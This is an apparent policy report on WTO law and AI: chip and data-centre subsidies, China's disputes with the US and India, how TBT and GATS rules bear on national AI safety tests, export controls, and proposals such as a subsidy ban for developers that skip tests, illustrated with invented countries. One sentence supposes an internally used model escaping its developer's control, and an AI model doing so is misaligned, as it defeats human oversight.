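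The SCM Agreement probably does not cover the most widely available tax break for American data centres. A 2025 law lets US businesses deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they start using it. A company that buys $100 billion of servers and pays tax at 21% saves $21 billion at once, instead of $4.2 billion a year for five years. At 5% interest, getting the money early is worth about $1.9 billion. But the deduction is also open to farmers and furniture makers, so it normally does not count as specific under the agreement.

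### China's cases against the United States and India

In its case against the Inflation Reduction Act, China challenged a subsidy with the kind of condition that the SCM Agreement bans. The US law offered larger tax credits to clean-energy projects that used only American iron and steel and a minimum share of American components. Naidu puts that share at 40%, rising to 55%. A $100 million solar farm could typically get a $30 million credit, plus another $10 million if it met these requirements.

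The United States did not deny that the bonus broke WTO rules; its only defence was that the bonus protected public morals against unfair, non-market practices. The panel rejected this defence in January 2026, partly because projects using foreign steel still got the basic credit and the steel rule excluded suppliers from friendly countries as well as from China. China also submitted evidence of US intervention in its own economy, including the CHIPS Act and an order on AI "dominance". The panel found that this cast doubt on the idea that Americans morally objected to all non-market conduct.

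The panel recommended that the United States withdraw the bonus by 1 October 2026, according to Reuters' *WTO panel backs China in case against US clean energy subsidies* (2026). The United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which has no members, so the recommendation did not become binding and the ruling did not end the bonus. China had also challenged a tax credit for electric vehicles, but dropped that claim after Congress ended the credit.

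China has two similar cases against India. In the first, the WTO set up a panel in February 2026 to review India's incentives for making batteries, cars and electric vehicles, which China says discriminate against foreign goods, according to SUFE's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles*. In May, India blocked China's first request for a panel in the second case and accused China of "mercantilism", Kanth reports. The WTO agreed in June to examine that case, which covers solar incentives and tariffs on technology goods, according to BSS's *WTO to examine Chinese complaint over India solar, IT measures* (2026). China says the solar incentives depend on using locally made components, according to SolarQuarter's *WTO establishes panel to review India's solar incentives and import tariffs* (2026).

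Both Indian cases were still pending in August, according to *India's WTO battles* (2026). If China wins, India could also appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members.

### Competing ideas for tighter rules

According to Naidu, the EU wants stronger limits on excessive subsidies and on state-owned companies that don't act commercially. It also suggests treating reported subsidies more favourably, which would give governments a reason to report them. China supports talks on limiting subsidies that distort competition, according to The Standard's *China backs talks on fair competition subsidies vice commerce minister says*. But Third World Network reports that China has also pointed out that no WTO agreement defines "overcapacity". China also rejected an OECD finding that industrial subsidies, driven largely by China, had reached their highest level since the global financial crisis.

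The United States is working mainly outside the WTO. In October 2026, it and 14 trading partners promised to tackle excess manufacturing capacity, including in chips, according to Law360's *US, 14 Allies Pledge Coordination On EV, Chip Overproduction*. Naidu argues that a country that runs a banned subsidy and avoids the consequences cannot lead a campaign against other countries' subsidies. This criticism of American credibility is fair, but it doesn't make Chinese subsidies less harmful to competitors.

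African members want to bring back the category of subsidies protected from challenge. Under it, governments could pay up to 75% of the cost of companies' industrial research. A revived version could therefore protect a large part of public support for AI research.

### How much AI spending a subsidy rule could reach

Most of the money for AI computing is private. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan capital spending of up to about $740 billion in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). Kim cites a 2024 estimate that governments worldwide had spent or promised $380 billion for semiconductors. Spread over five years, that would be $76 billion a year, about a tenth of what the four companies plan for 2026.

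The comparison is rough. Some of the public money pays for chips in cars and washing machines, while Amazon's spending includes warehouses. The $380 billion also leaves out newer programmes and most help with power and land. An OECD database covers support for 482 large companies in 14 sectors, according to Third World Network. These are manufacturing sectors, so the database is of limited use for measuring support for cloud computing. The public share is probably higher in China, where the state is a major investor in chipmakers.

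Tighter rules might still slow a race in computing. Governments subsidise chip factories partly because their rivals do, and a shared limit would let them all spend less without falling behind. Factories take years to build and can cost more than $20 billion each, so some companies might not build them without public money. If companies start fewer factories now, the supply of AI chips could be smaller in the early 2030s.

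The opposing view is that companies would buy nearly as much computing anyway. Suppose new rules removed subsidies worth 10% of the price of AI chips, and chips made up 60% of the cost of a data centre. Computing would become 6% more expensive, and a company with a fixed budget would buy almost 6% less of it. But the four companies plan to raise their capital spending by up to 80% in 2026, from the roughly $410 billion that Tom's Hardware reports for 2025. At 80% a year, their spending would grow enough to offset the higher price in about five weeks.

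Subsidy limits could make chips cheaper, because many governments pay companies to build factories in places where production costs more than in Taiwan. Without that money, companies might make the same number of chips in fewer countries. Governments could also switch to support that the rules barely cover, such as share purchases at market prices, general tax breaks or military contracts.

Over the next few years, the second view seems more convincing for the United States, where private demand drives most of the spending. Limits could have more effect in China, because its chipmakers rely more on state support and because US export controls restrict which foreign chips its AI companies can buy. But for the same reasons, China would be unlikely to accept strict limits unless the United States relaxed those controls.

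A limit on subsidies would also have to distinguish between kinds of AI spending. Under the current rules, a grant to one company for safety testing can count as a subsidy, as can a grant for more chips.

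## How existing WTO law treats AI safety regulation and chip export controls

A government can also regulate AI companies directly. The WTO has no rules written for AI, but its general rules on goods and services already limit what governments may do.

Suppose Arvik, the rich country in the fisheries examples, bans the sale of AI models that have not passed a safety test. In the test, experts try to get the model to help them make a biological weapon, and it fails if its help is useful. Testing takes three months and costs the developer $2 million. A foreign company sells one model in Arvik in two forms, installed on a $40,000 hospital computer and through a website for $20 a month. The computer is a good and the website provides a service, so Arvik's ban has to satisfy two WTO agreements.

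### A model sold inside a machine

The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement) covers compulsory rules on the characteristics of goods and the procedures for checking compliance. *From Transparency to Standards* (Azevedo, 2025) examines whether the agreement covers the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that puts stricter duties on riskier systems. Many of those duties concern how a company develops its system, and WTO judges treat such duties as covered only if they are closely enough linked to the product's characteristics. But a panel on EU biofuel rules accepted that being "renewable" can be a characteristic of a fuel, and Azevedo thinks similar reasoning could apply to AI. Arvik's rule is an easier case because it tests what the finished model does.

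Arvik would normally have to notify the WTO of its draft rule while there was still time to change it, and consider other members' comments. In a safety or security emergency, it could adopt the rule first and notify the WTO immediately afterwards.

It would also have to build on relevant international standards, unless these were ineffective or inappropriate for its purpose. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how organisations manage AI, but not whether a model can help someone make a weapon, so Arvik could reasonably write its own test.

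The rule must not restrict trade more than necessary, taking account of "the risks non-fulfilment would create". A small chance of mass deaths could therefore justify an expensive test, though Arvik would need some evidence that models can give dangerous help. A government challenging the rule would have to propose a less restrictive alternative that protected people equally well. A warning label would be cheaper but wouldn't stop a terrorist. Accepting results from competent foreign laboratories is a better alternative, since a developer that had passed the same test at home would save $2 million and three months. If Arvik refused such results, the refusal would probably be the weakest part of its rule.

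Governments have defended strict safety rules successfully. In 2020 the Appellate Body upheld Australia's plain-packaging rules for cigarettes. Governments are more likely to lose when their rules exempt domestic producers. In 2012 the United States lost a case because it had banned clove cigarettes, which came mostly from Indonesia, but not menthol ones, which American companies made. Arvik would risk losing for the same reason if it exempted a domestic model that was as dangerous as those it restricted.

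### The same model online

The website falls under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), whose main duties depend on what each member has promised. The WTO's *Trading with Intelligence* (2024) describes developing and implementing AI as essentially a computer service. Of the WTO's 141 lists of services commitments, 84 include computer services, and only 53 of those cover the whole sector. If Arvik had made no commitment, it could ban every foreign AI website, but it would still have to treat all foreign countries alike. A medical chatbot might instead count as a health service, and Arvik might have opened computer services to foreign suppliers but not health services.

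If Arvik has promised full market access, it cannot set quotas. In 2005 WTO judges ruled that an American ban on online gambling amounted to a quota of zero. Arvik's rule is different because any model that passes the test can enter the market. A ban on all models above a certain size, with no way to qualify, would look more like the gambling ban.

Arvik could still defend such a ban as necessary to protect human life or public order. The United States used a similar defence, based on public morals, which mostly persuaded the judges but failed because American law appeared to let domestic companies take online bets on horse races.

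| | Hospital computer | Website |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | TBT Agreement | GATS |
| Must Arvik notify the draft rule? | Usually | No |
| Must it treat foreign and domestic suppliers equally? | Yes | Only where it has promised to |
| Must it treat all foreign countries equally? | Yes | Yes, apart from exemptions it has listed |
| Must the test be no stricter than necessary? | Yes | There is no general duty, but necessity matters if Arvik relies on an exception |

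The gap in advance notice is smaller for the 72 governments that have adopted newer rules on regulating services. These rules provide for publishing draft licensing requirements and technical standards and letting interested people comment on them.

A rule based on a developer's nationality would be harder to defend than Arvik's test. *China slams EU's revised Cybersecurity Act, alleging protectionism* (Kanth, 2026) reports that in June 2026 China criticized the Act in the WTO's services council, objecting that the EU would identify "countries posing cybersecurity concerns" on non-technical grounds.

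It is less clear which agreement applies when a customer downloads a model and runs it at home, because members have never settled whether downloaded software is a good or a service. Governments have discussed AI rules in the TBT committee anyway.

### What members have notified and disputed

Azevedo estimates that members had notified the committee of more than 500 measures on digital products by June 2025. That total includes rules on drones, 5G and connected devices, so the number for AI alone is much smaller. The EU notified its draft AI Act in November 2021. Kenya made the first AI-specific notification from a developing country in April 2024, submitting a code of practice.

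A member that objects to another's measure can raise a "specific trade concern" in the committee. Azevedo counts about 50 concerns over digital products. In *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements?*, Lachmann (2025) uses somewhat different criteria and counts 47, all but one of which involved China, the EU or the United States.

China raised a concern about the AI Act in March 2022. It called the definition of an AI system too broad and asked the EU to drop a requirement that would give authorities access to source code. The EU replied that its definition drew on the OECD's, and that authorities would have to give reasons before they could see the code. China later questioned the testing procedures and the size of the fines.

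China eventually stopped asking for a new definition, but the EU's final law kept a broad one. Lachmann concludes that the EU was explaining its law more than negotiating over it. Other disputes have lasted much longer. Members raised concerns about China's Cybersecurity Law 26 times between 2017 and November 2025, and China showed no sign of being willing to change it.

These discussions give companies early warning of new rules and let officials point out mistakes. There is little evidence that the discussions force governments to weaken rules they care about. However, the WTO's *Goods Council agrees to modernize notification reporting, reviews trade concerns* (2026) reports that governments considered 85 of 241 trade concerns (35%) in a related body fully or partly resolved.

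### Source code and safety audits

Some trade agreements outside the WTO limit regulators more directly. Several forbid governments to require access to a program's source code, its human-readable text, as a condition of sale, because software companies fear that governments will pass the code to local rivals.

The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, also protects algorithms expressed in source code. It exempts regulators and courts that need the code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination or legal case, provided they keep it confidential. Sanchez-Graells points out in *Protecting procurement's AI gatekeeping role in domestic law, and trade agreements?* that government purchasing is usually exempt too. A ministry can therefore ask for the code when it buys an AI system.

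Irion (2022) examines whether such clauses could prevent governments from requiring independent audits or access to the technical interfaces that auditors use to study a system. *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* (Irion, Dorobantu and colleagues, 2024) recommends removing the clauses or rewriting them to protect trade secrets without obstructing regulators.

Arvik's test should be fairly safe from these clauses, because testers only need to query the model. They would also learn little from source code about what a large model can do, because its abilities depend mostly on its weights, the billions of numbers it learns in training. It is unclear whether a clause on source code protects weights.

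The clauses could cause more trouble if Arvik required every developer to hand over its training code before selling a model. Arvik would call this an "examination", but a developer's government could argue that the exception covers only specific cases, not routine disclosure by a whole industry. An exception for regulators may also not cover university researchers or private auditors unless they work on a regulator's behalf.

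There is some evidence that these commitments have already influenced a law. The news report *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes* describes internal European Commission documents that Irion obtained through a freedom of information request. The documents indicate that a digital trade agreement led the EU to restrict access to source code in the draft AI Act. The EU also told China in the TBT committee that these limits were in line with the EU's international commitments.

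In May 2026, the European Parliament's *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy* called for trade agreements to preserve the technical access that regulators need to enforce the AI Act. It also called for civil society groups and independent researchers to have access to source code and algorithms, which goes much further than access for regulators and would give companies more reason to worry about leaks.

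The WTO's Agreement on Electronic Commerce has no source-code clause. Azevedo notes that negotiators postponed the subject after the United States withdrew its support. Participants hope to bring the agreement into force by mid-2027, according to Omnitrans' *WTO members are working to bring an E-Commerce agreement into force* (2026). CCIA's *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions* (2026) tracks source-code disclosure, among other subjects, in the second Trump administration's bilateral deals.

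### China's complaint about chip export controls

Export controls restrict who can buy the hardware for advanced AI. Article XI of the GATT forbids governments from banning or limiting exports, including through licences, although it allows export taxes. The most-favoured-nation rule covers exports too, so a government ordinarily may not let companies export a chip freely to Japan but block its export to China.

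On 12 December 2022, China requested consultations at the WTO over the US licensing rules of that October for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Kanth (2022), in *China initiates dispute at WTO over US sanctions in CHIPS Act*, reports that it accused the United States of overstretching the idea of national security. (The export rules are separate from the subsidies in the CHIPS Act.)

China could have requested a panel 60 days later but does not appear to have done so. A victory would have had little practical value, because the United States could have appealed to the empty Appellate Body. China also restricts its own exports of rare earths, which chipmakers need, so it may not want a ruling that narrows the security exception.

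### Who decides what national security requires

Chip export controls appear to break both GATT rules unless the security exception applies. Article XXI lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in circumstances that include the supply of goods, directly or indirectly, to a military establishment and "war or other emergency in international relations".

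The United States argues that the words "it considers" in the security exception leave the whole decision to the government using it. In 2019 a panel became the first to reject that view. It ruled that a government may largely decide for itself what its security requires, but that a panel can check whether an emergency exists and whether the measure is plausibly connected to it. Later panels also held that they could review the use of the exception.

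| Panel ruling | Measure | Did the exception apply? |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | Russian limits on the transit of Ukrainian goods | Yes, because of the conflict between the two countries |
| June 2020 | Saudi measures affecting a Qatari broadcaster | Partly: the failure to prosecute a pirate channel had no plausible link to the emergency |
| December 2022 | US tariffs on steel and aluminium | No: global overcapacity was not an emergency in international relations |
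| December 2022 | US rule that goods from Hong Kong be labelled as made in China | No: the tensions were not serious enough |

The United States appealed the 2022 rulings against it to the Appellate Body, which had no members, so the rulings never became binding. In the chip case, when Taiwan asked to join the consultations, citing its 26% share of world semiconductor revenue, USTR repeated the US position that WTO rules do not allow review of national security issues.

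The United States has been less absolute about other countries' security measures. Lachmann describes a TBT committee discussion in which India argued that the TBT Agreement did not cover its telecoms rules because they protected national security. The United States replied that the agreement lists national security among the legitimate aims of technical rules, which implies that such rules must still meet the agreement's conditions.

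The panels' reading would probably give the United States a better defence for chips than it had for steel. The United States could argue that advanced chips end up supplying China's armed forces, directly or indirectly, and so would not have to prove an emergency. This argument is strongest for sales to military laboratories and weaker for chips that run shopping websites, though a panel might accept that a government can't control where a chip goes after export.

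### How far a national safety rule can go

A safety rule can also affect only foreign companies without naming any country. Suppose Arvik's test covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing, and no Arvik company has trained one that large. A panel would probably ask whether the threshold reflects a real difference in danger. Arvik could defend the threshold with evidence that smaller models give little help with weapons, but would struggle if a domestic model just below it gave the same help as the foreign models above it.

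WTO law leaves governments considerable room to require safety tests, and even to ban dangerous models, if they treat suppliers fairly and can explain the risk. They have less freedom to choose which countries' models to trust, unless they can rely on the security exception. Enforcement is weak, so a large country could keep an unlawful rule for years, while a smaller one might drop a lawful rule for fear of a long case or retaliation outside the WTO.

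These agreements do not require governments to test AI models. If Arvik's neighbour lets companies sell models that fail the test, Arvik can keep those models out of its own market, but it has no WTO case against the neighbour for failing to regulate.

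## Whether the WTO could host AI safety rules

A new WTO rule could give Arvik such a case. The rule might oblige every member to require safety tests for advanced AI models or to report serious incidents. Most people who want trade bodies to work on AI have proposed something much weaker.

### The proposals

The World Economic Forum's white paper *ChatWTO* (2024) calls for "common ground rules" on generative AI at the WTO. Its practical suggestions are modest. Delegates would attend teaching sessions, governments would present their AI laws to each other, and a new committee would study how trade rules apply to AI. The paper concedes that members were unlikely to start new negotiations soon and the WTO would move more slowly than the technology.

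The paper's most useful idea is that WTO committees could refer to AI safety tests written by outside expert bodies. The WTO's food safety agreement already does this for pesticide residues, referring to outside standards instead of setting its own limits.

Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, is more cautious. "The WTO is not an AI regulator," he writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Trade* (2026), a discussion paper for parliamentarians who met in Yaoundé in March. He wants governments to tell each other early about major AI measures and to make their audits and paperwork compatible. He thinks a general agreement on export controls is unlikely in the near term. Until then, members could use Trade Policy Reviews to ask whether a government's chip restrictions are targeted, proportionate and limited in time.

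Other writers have given up on the WTO for now. Kushe and Mugdha (2025), in *Why Free Trade Agreements are the Best Bet*, propose that parties to bilateral trade deals notify each other of AI safety incidents and, except in urgent security cases, of planned controls on chip exports. A joint committee could update definitions and conduct audits. They count only 18 trade agreements with provisions on AI, and most of these commit the parties to little more than trying to cooperate. Khorana and Mahate (2026), in *Rule-Makers, Rule-Takers, and Domestic Regulatory Space*, examine 16 agreements, involving 50 countries, that have AI-relevant provisions.

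A planned digital agreement in Southeast Asia may go further. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), from the UN's telecoms agency, predicted that it would require shared AI testbeds and common safeguards for "high-impact" models. Governments can sign such deals without the approval of other WTO members. But a deal between countries that mostly import AI has limited influence on how American and Chinese companies develop it.

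*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) makes the toughest proposal. A new international organisation would certify countries that oversee AI properly, rather than certifying companies. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

Such bans would treat WTO members differently, so they would need an exception. In the closest precedent, the United States banned shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 WTO judges ruled against the way it applied the ban, partly because it effectively required other countries to copy the American programme. In 2001 they accepted a revised version that recognised comparably effective programmes. A ban based on certifying AI oversight would have a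 better chance of qualifying for an exception if countries could earn the certificate with different laws.

Members could also grant a waiver, which suspends a WTO rule for a particular purpose. They granted one in 2003 for the Kimberley Process, a certification scheme meant to stop rebel groups from selling diamonds to fund wars. Its participants ban trade in rough diamonds with countries outside the scheme. Members normally grant waivers by consensus, so a country that expected to lose its AI exports could block one.

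### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

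Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that AI had "some bad elements" to manage, but said "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (IANS, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

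These announcements do not oblige either government to require safety tests. New US restrictions on AI chips and an unfinished tariff deal could also strain relations, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). But two governments can quickly change an arrangement between them, and no third country can veto it. An incident channel could carry a warning within hours, whereas many WTO members file their subsidy reports years late.

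A separate treaty could include more countries and employ its own experts. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends one that would require audits of any AI project that uses more than a set amount of computing. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable.

Such a treaty would face the same political disagreements that hold up the WTO. Carnegie Endowment (2024) points out that differences between the American, European and Chinese approaches to technology have already led to bitter contests over who runs the ITU. A new AI body's main advantage over the WTO would be its technical staff.

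### What the WTO has to offer

The WTO's members include the United States, China and, unusually, Taiwan. Taiwan and South Korea manufacture most of the world's advanced chips, so Taiwan could do a great deal to enforce a treaty on AI. But Taiwan does not belong to the UN, and a UN treaty would probably leave it out. In the WTO, it has the same vote as any other member.

WTO rules are also binding, and a government that wins a case can get permission to retaliate. By contrast, Kushe and Mugdha note that the AI principles of the OECD, UNESCO and the G20 are non-binding. The empty Appellate Body weakens this advantage, except in disputes between members that have joined the interim arrangement for appeals.

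Another attraction is that WTO members can trade concessions on different subjects. A government with little interest in AI safety might accept a testing rule in return for lower tariffs on its farm exports.

Linking subjects can also cause several deals to fail together. In Yaoundé, the United States wanted a permanent ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as streamed films. Some developing countries tied the length of that ban to protection from certain complaints about intellectual property, and members made formal adoption of a WTO reform plan depend on a deal on the duties. IISD's *World Trade Organization 14th Ministerial Conference Outcomes* reports that the conference adopted none of the three. An AI safety rule in a similar package could fail because of a dispute over customs duties.

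In *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law*, Sekine (2024) considers WTO rules unsuited to governing AI. The WTO has nobody who can test a model or inspect a data centre. Governments also regard advanced AI as a military asset, so they would probably invoke the security exception whenever a rule affected their most capable systems. Smaller members already struggle with the workload. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'* (2026) reports that several complained in October that WTO reform alone involved too many meetings.

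The WTO seems a poor place to write safety tests or check whether companies have passed them. It could be more useful for attaching trade consequences to findings that experts make elsewhere, as the 2022 Agreement does for findings of illegal fishing.

### How a safety rule could enter WTO law

| Route | What it needs | Experience so far | Outlook for an AI safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment | Normally consensus, then 111 acceptances | The 2022 Agreement took over 20 years to negotiate and 39 months to enter into force | Poor while the United States opposes AI regulation |
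| Plurilateral agreement | Consensus, even from members that stay out | Members have blocked agreements on investment and e-commerce | Poor unless members agree on new safeguards |
| Promises in services schedules | Governments willing to make them | Rules on licensing and standards apply to 58 members | The best of the binding routes |
| Waiver for an outside treaty | Normally consensus | Rough diamonds since 2003 | Depends on who opposes the treaty |
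| Committee guidance | Consensus in the committee | Members already discuss AI rules in the TBT committee | Good, but it creates no new duty |

The investment agreement shows that a single member can block a plurilateral deal. It has the support of 131 members, including 94 developing countries. In St. Martin News Network's *Impasse at the WTO on investment facilitation*, Karl Sauvant and Rajesh Aggarwal stress that the agreement is modest, aiming to make procedures for foreign investors clearer and simpler without opening markets or letting investors sue governments. South Africa and Türkiye eventually withdrew their objections, but India did not.

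India argues that plurilateral deals could erode the WTO's founding principles, and wants members to agree on safeguards first. Mehta (2026) counters in *India's WTO Paradox* that India's resistance clashes with its own economic reforms. In September 2026 India circulated principles for the safeguards. Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026) reports that experts disagree on whether this is a real change of position. Members would still have to turn the principles into rules, which could take a long time.

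The 67 participants in the e-commerce agreement planned to get around a similar blockage by starting to apply the deal among themselves. Under the plan, the WTO's director-general would hold the ratification documents, and the Secretariat would provide support, including in disputes.

India and Pakistan questioned whether the group behind the e-commerce deal could use the WTO's staff without the other members' consent. The United States and Brazil, which normally accept work by smaller groups, raised concerns too, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan* (2026). The United States said the deal was "not a WTO agreement". In October it argued that the director-general had no authority to hold the documents, and the EU disagreed.

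The participants are continuing anyway. Switzerland is consulting the public on the agreement until 28 January 2027, according to Ziegler's law blog. An AI safety group could likewise agree on binding rules among its members. But if it can't count on the WTO's staff or dispute system, it gains little by negotiating there.

Governments can get around a veto by writing rules into their services schedules. They did this with the newer rules on regulating services, which they finished negotiating in December 2021 and which took effect for the first participants in February 2024. The WTO's *Services domestic regulation disciplines enter into force for Kazakhstan* (2026) reports that 58 of the 72 participants have written these rules into their schedules.

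Those rules limit how governments regulate, whereas an AI safety rule would require them to regulate. There is a precedent for that too. In 1997 dozens of governments promised in their services schedules to stop dominant telephone companies from abusing their position, and in 2004 a WTO panel found that Mexico had broken this promise. A government could similarly promise to require safety tests from AI developers, and other members could bring a case if it didn't, but only governments that chose to make the promise would be bound by it.

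### A subsidy ban for developers that skip tests

If members adapted the 2022 Agreement's ban on subsidies for illegal fishing, the new rule might read, "No member shall subsidise an AI developer that a recognised authority has found to have skipped a required safety test." The authority could be the regulator in the developer's home country or in a country where the developer sells its model, or an international testing body if governments created one.

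Tessel, an invented developer based in Belmark, sells its model in Arvik, where the three-month safety test applies. It runs the model in a data centre in Maruna, which gives Tessel an electricity discount worth $26 million a year.

On 1 March, Tessel releases a new version in Arvik without taking the test. Arvik's regulator notifies Belmark and Maruna and gives them 30 days to respond. Belmark relays Tessel's defence that the new version is only a small update to a model that passed last year. A patrol crew can usually tell whether a trawler is inside a boundary, but there is no obvious line between an update and a new model. Arvik would need to have published a threshold, such as a set increase in the computing used for training.

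On 1 June, the regulator finds that Tessel skipped a required test and suspends sales until Tessel passes the test. The regulator reports the finding to a WTO committee, naming the model version and the missing test. The report need not describe anything dangerous the model can do. A rule based on dangerous test results would be harder to administer, because governments would not want to share details that could help someone make a weapon.

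Maruna must now withhold the discount for at least as long as the suspension lasts. If Tessel takes the test immediately and passes on 1 September, it loses three months of sales in Arvik and $6.5 million of the discount. That may be less than it gained by releasing the model early. A two-year minimum ban would cost Tessel $52 million. The 2022 Agreement has no fixed minimum, so the drafters of an AI rule should add one.

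If Maruna keeps paying, Arvik can bring a WTO case. The panel would check whether the discount is a specific subsidy, whether Tessel received it, and whether Arvik gave proper notice and had facts to support its finding. The panel would not have to decide whether the model is dangerous. The rule could use the SCM Agreement's definition of a subsidy, as the 2022 Agreement does, but would have to state that it also covers support for services.

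### Who would escape the ban

The rule would not cover developers that receive no subsidies. This gap is much bigger than in fishing because private investors fund most AI computing. The rule would also have no effect where the law requires no tests, since developers there would have no required tests to skip.

A government could protect a favoured AI company by not investigating it, as a coastal state can do with its own fishing fleet. Foreign regulators could still act if the company sold its model abroad. But they would probably never learn about a model the company used only in its own laboratories, even though such a model could be stolen or escape the company's control. Military systems would almost certainly be exempt.

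Developers might also split themselves into several companies, so that one skipped the tests while another collected the subsidies. A ban could partly prevent this by covering every company under the same control, much as the 2022 Agreement's definition of an operator includes anyone who controls a vessel. The ban should exempt grants for safety testing, which help developers comply.

The rule would also burden members unevenly. Chinese AI companies probably rely more on state support than American ones, so China could reasonably object that the rule was aimed at it. Members could respond by also barring offenders from government contracts, which matter to American developers, but that would give the United States more reason to reject the rule.

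Even so, the rule could influence developers that depend on cheap public electricity, land or loans. It would give a small country's regulator some power over a foreign company that could otherwise leave that country's market. It makes most sense as an addition to national testing laws, once several large markets have them.

### A deal among the countries with the most computing

A smaller group could promise to regulate developers directly. Each participant would commit in its services schedule to require safety tests and incident reports from anyone who uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model on its territory. Participants would accept each other's test results. The deal would take effect once participants hosted 90% of the world's advanced AI computing.

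Suppose one country hosts 60% of that computing, another 25%, four others 10% between them, and 40 small hosts the last 5%. Each of the two largest could block the deal by staying out. If those two were the United States and China, the deal would be impossible while Trump opposes "any form of robust regulation".

If all six of the larger hosts joined, they would have 95% of the world's computing, but the remaining 5% could still be enough to train a dangerous model. The same coverage would be enough for a tariff deal, because outsiders with 5% of the trade cost the participants very little.

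Suppose the world has 20 million advanced chips, each about as fast as Nvidia's H200, and the 40 small hosts have 25,000 chips each. Running at 40% of their top speed, 25,000 chips perform 10²⁶ operations in about 117 days, so any of the 40 could host a training run above the limit in about that time. If one outsider had all one million chips, the run would take three days.

A percentage of world computing is therefore the wrong threshold for a safety deal. The deal would have to include every country that could host such a run, or stop outsiders from getting enough chips. Restricting chips is conceivable because few places make advanced ones. But refusing to sell them to outsiders would normally break WTO rules on export limits and equal treatment, so the group would need a waiver or the security exception. The restriction also would not affect chips that outsiders already own.

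The agreement on mutual recognition of tests would be easier to reconcile with WTO law. Under the GATS, governments that recognise each other's standards must give other interested members a chance to negotiate similar terms. A country with a good testing laboratory could therefore ask to join, which would help the agreement spread.

Unlike a case under the subsidy ban, a case here could start without a regulator's finding. Participants would notify each other of their testing laws, the number of tests carried out and any serious incidents. If Belmark never passed a testing law, or passed one but never enforced it, Arvik could ask a panel to rule that Belmark had broken its promise. The panel could examine Belmark's laws and record, much as the 2004 panel did with Mexico's telephone rules.

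It would be much harder to prove that Belmark had ignored one particular training run. Customs records might show that 100,000 chips entered the country, but not whether a company used them to train one large model or to answer millions of customers' questions. The deal also would not cover models that stayed just below the limit, including any that developers later improved by other means.

### Inspections, deadlines and standards

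A body outside the WTO would have to inspect data centres to confirm what their chips were doing, and a WTO panel could at most rely on its findings. Inspectors might need computing logs, power records and access to the hardware, which companies and governments would be reluctant to share even with specialists.

The WTO is also too slow to stop a training run. At 40% of their top speed, 100,000 H200 chips can finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. A company could finish four such runs before a panel's deadline, even under the fast procedure for banned subsidies, and real cases usually take much longer. A ruling that ended a subsidy still couldn't recover a model that people had already copied.

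Trade rules are better suited to slower work, such as reporting national laws, setting conditions on public money and promoting common standards. Promoting standards needs no new WTO agreement, because under the TBT Agreement a panel already presumes that a safety rule is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade if it is based on a relevant international standard. If an expert body wrote a standard test for whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a small country could adopt it with much less fear of a WTO complaint.

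However, the standard would have to be demanding. Governments normally have to base their rules on international standards, so a weak standard could make a stricter national test harder to defend. AI companies would therefore have a reason to lobby for a weak standard.
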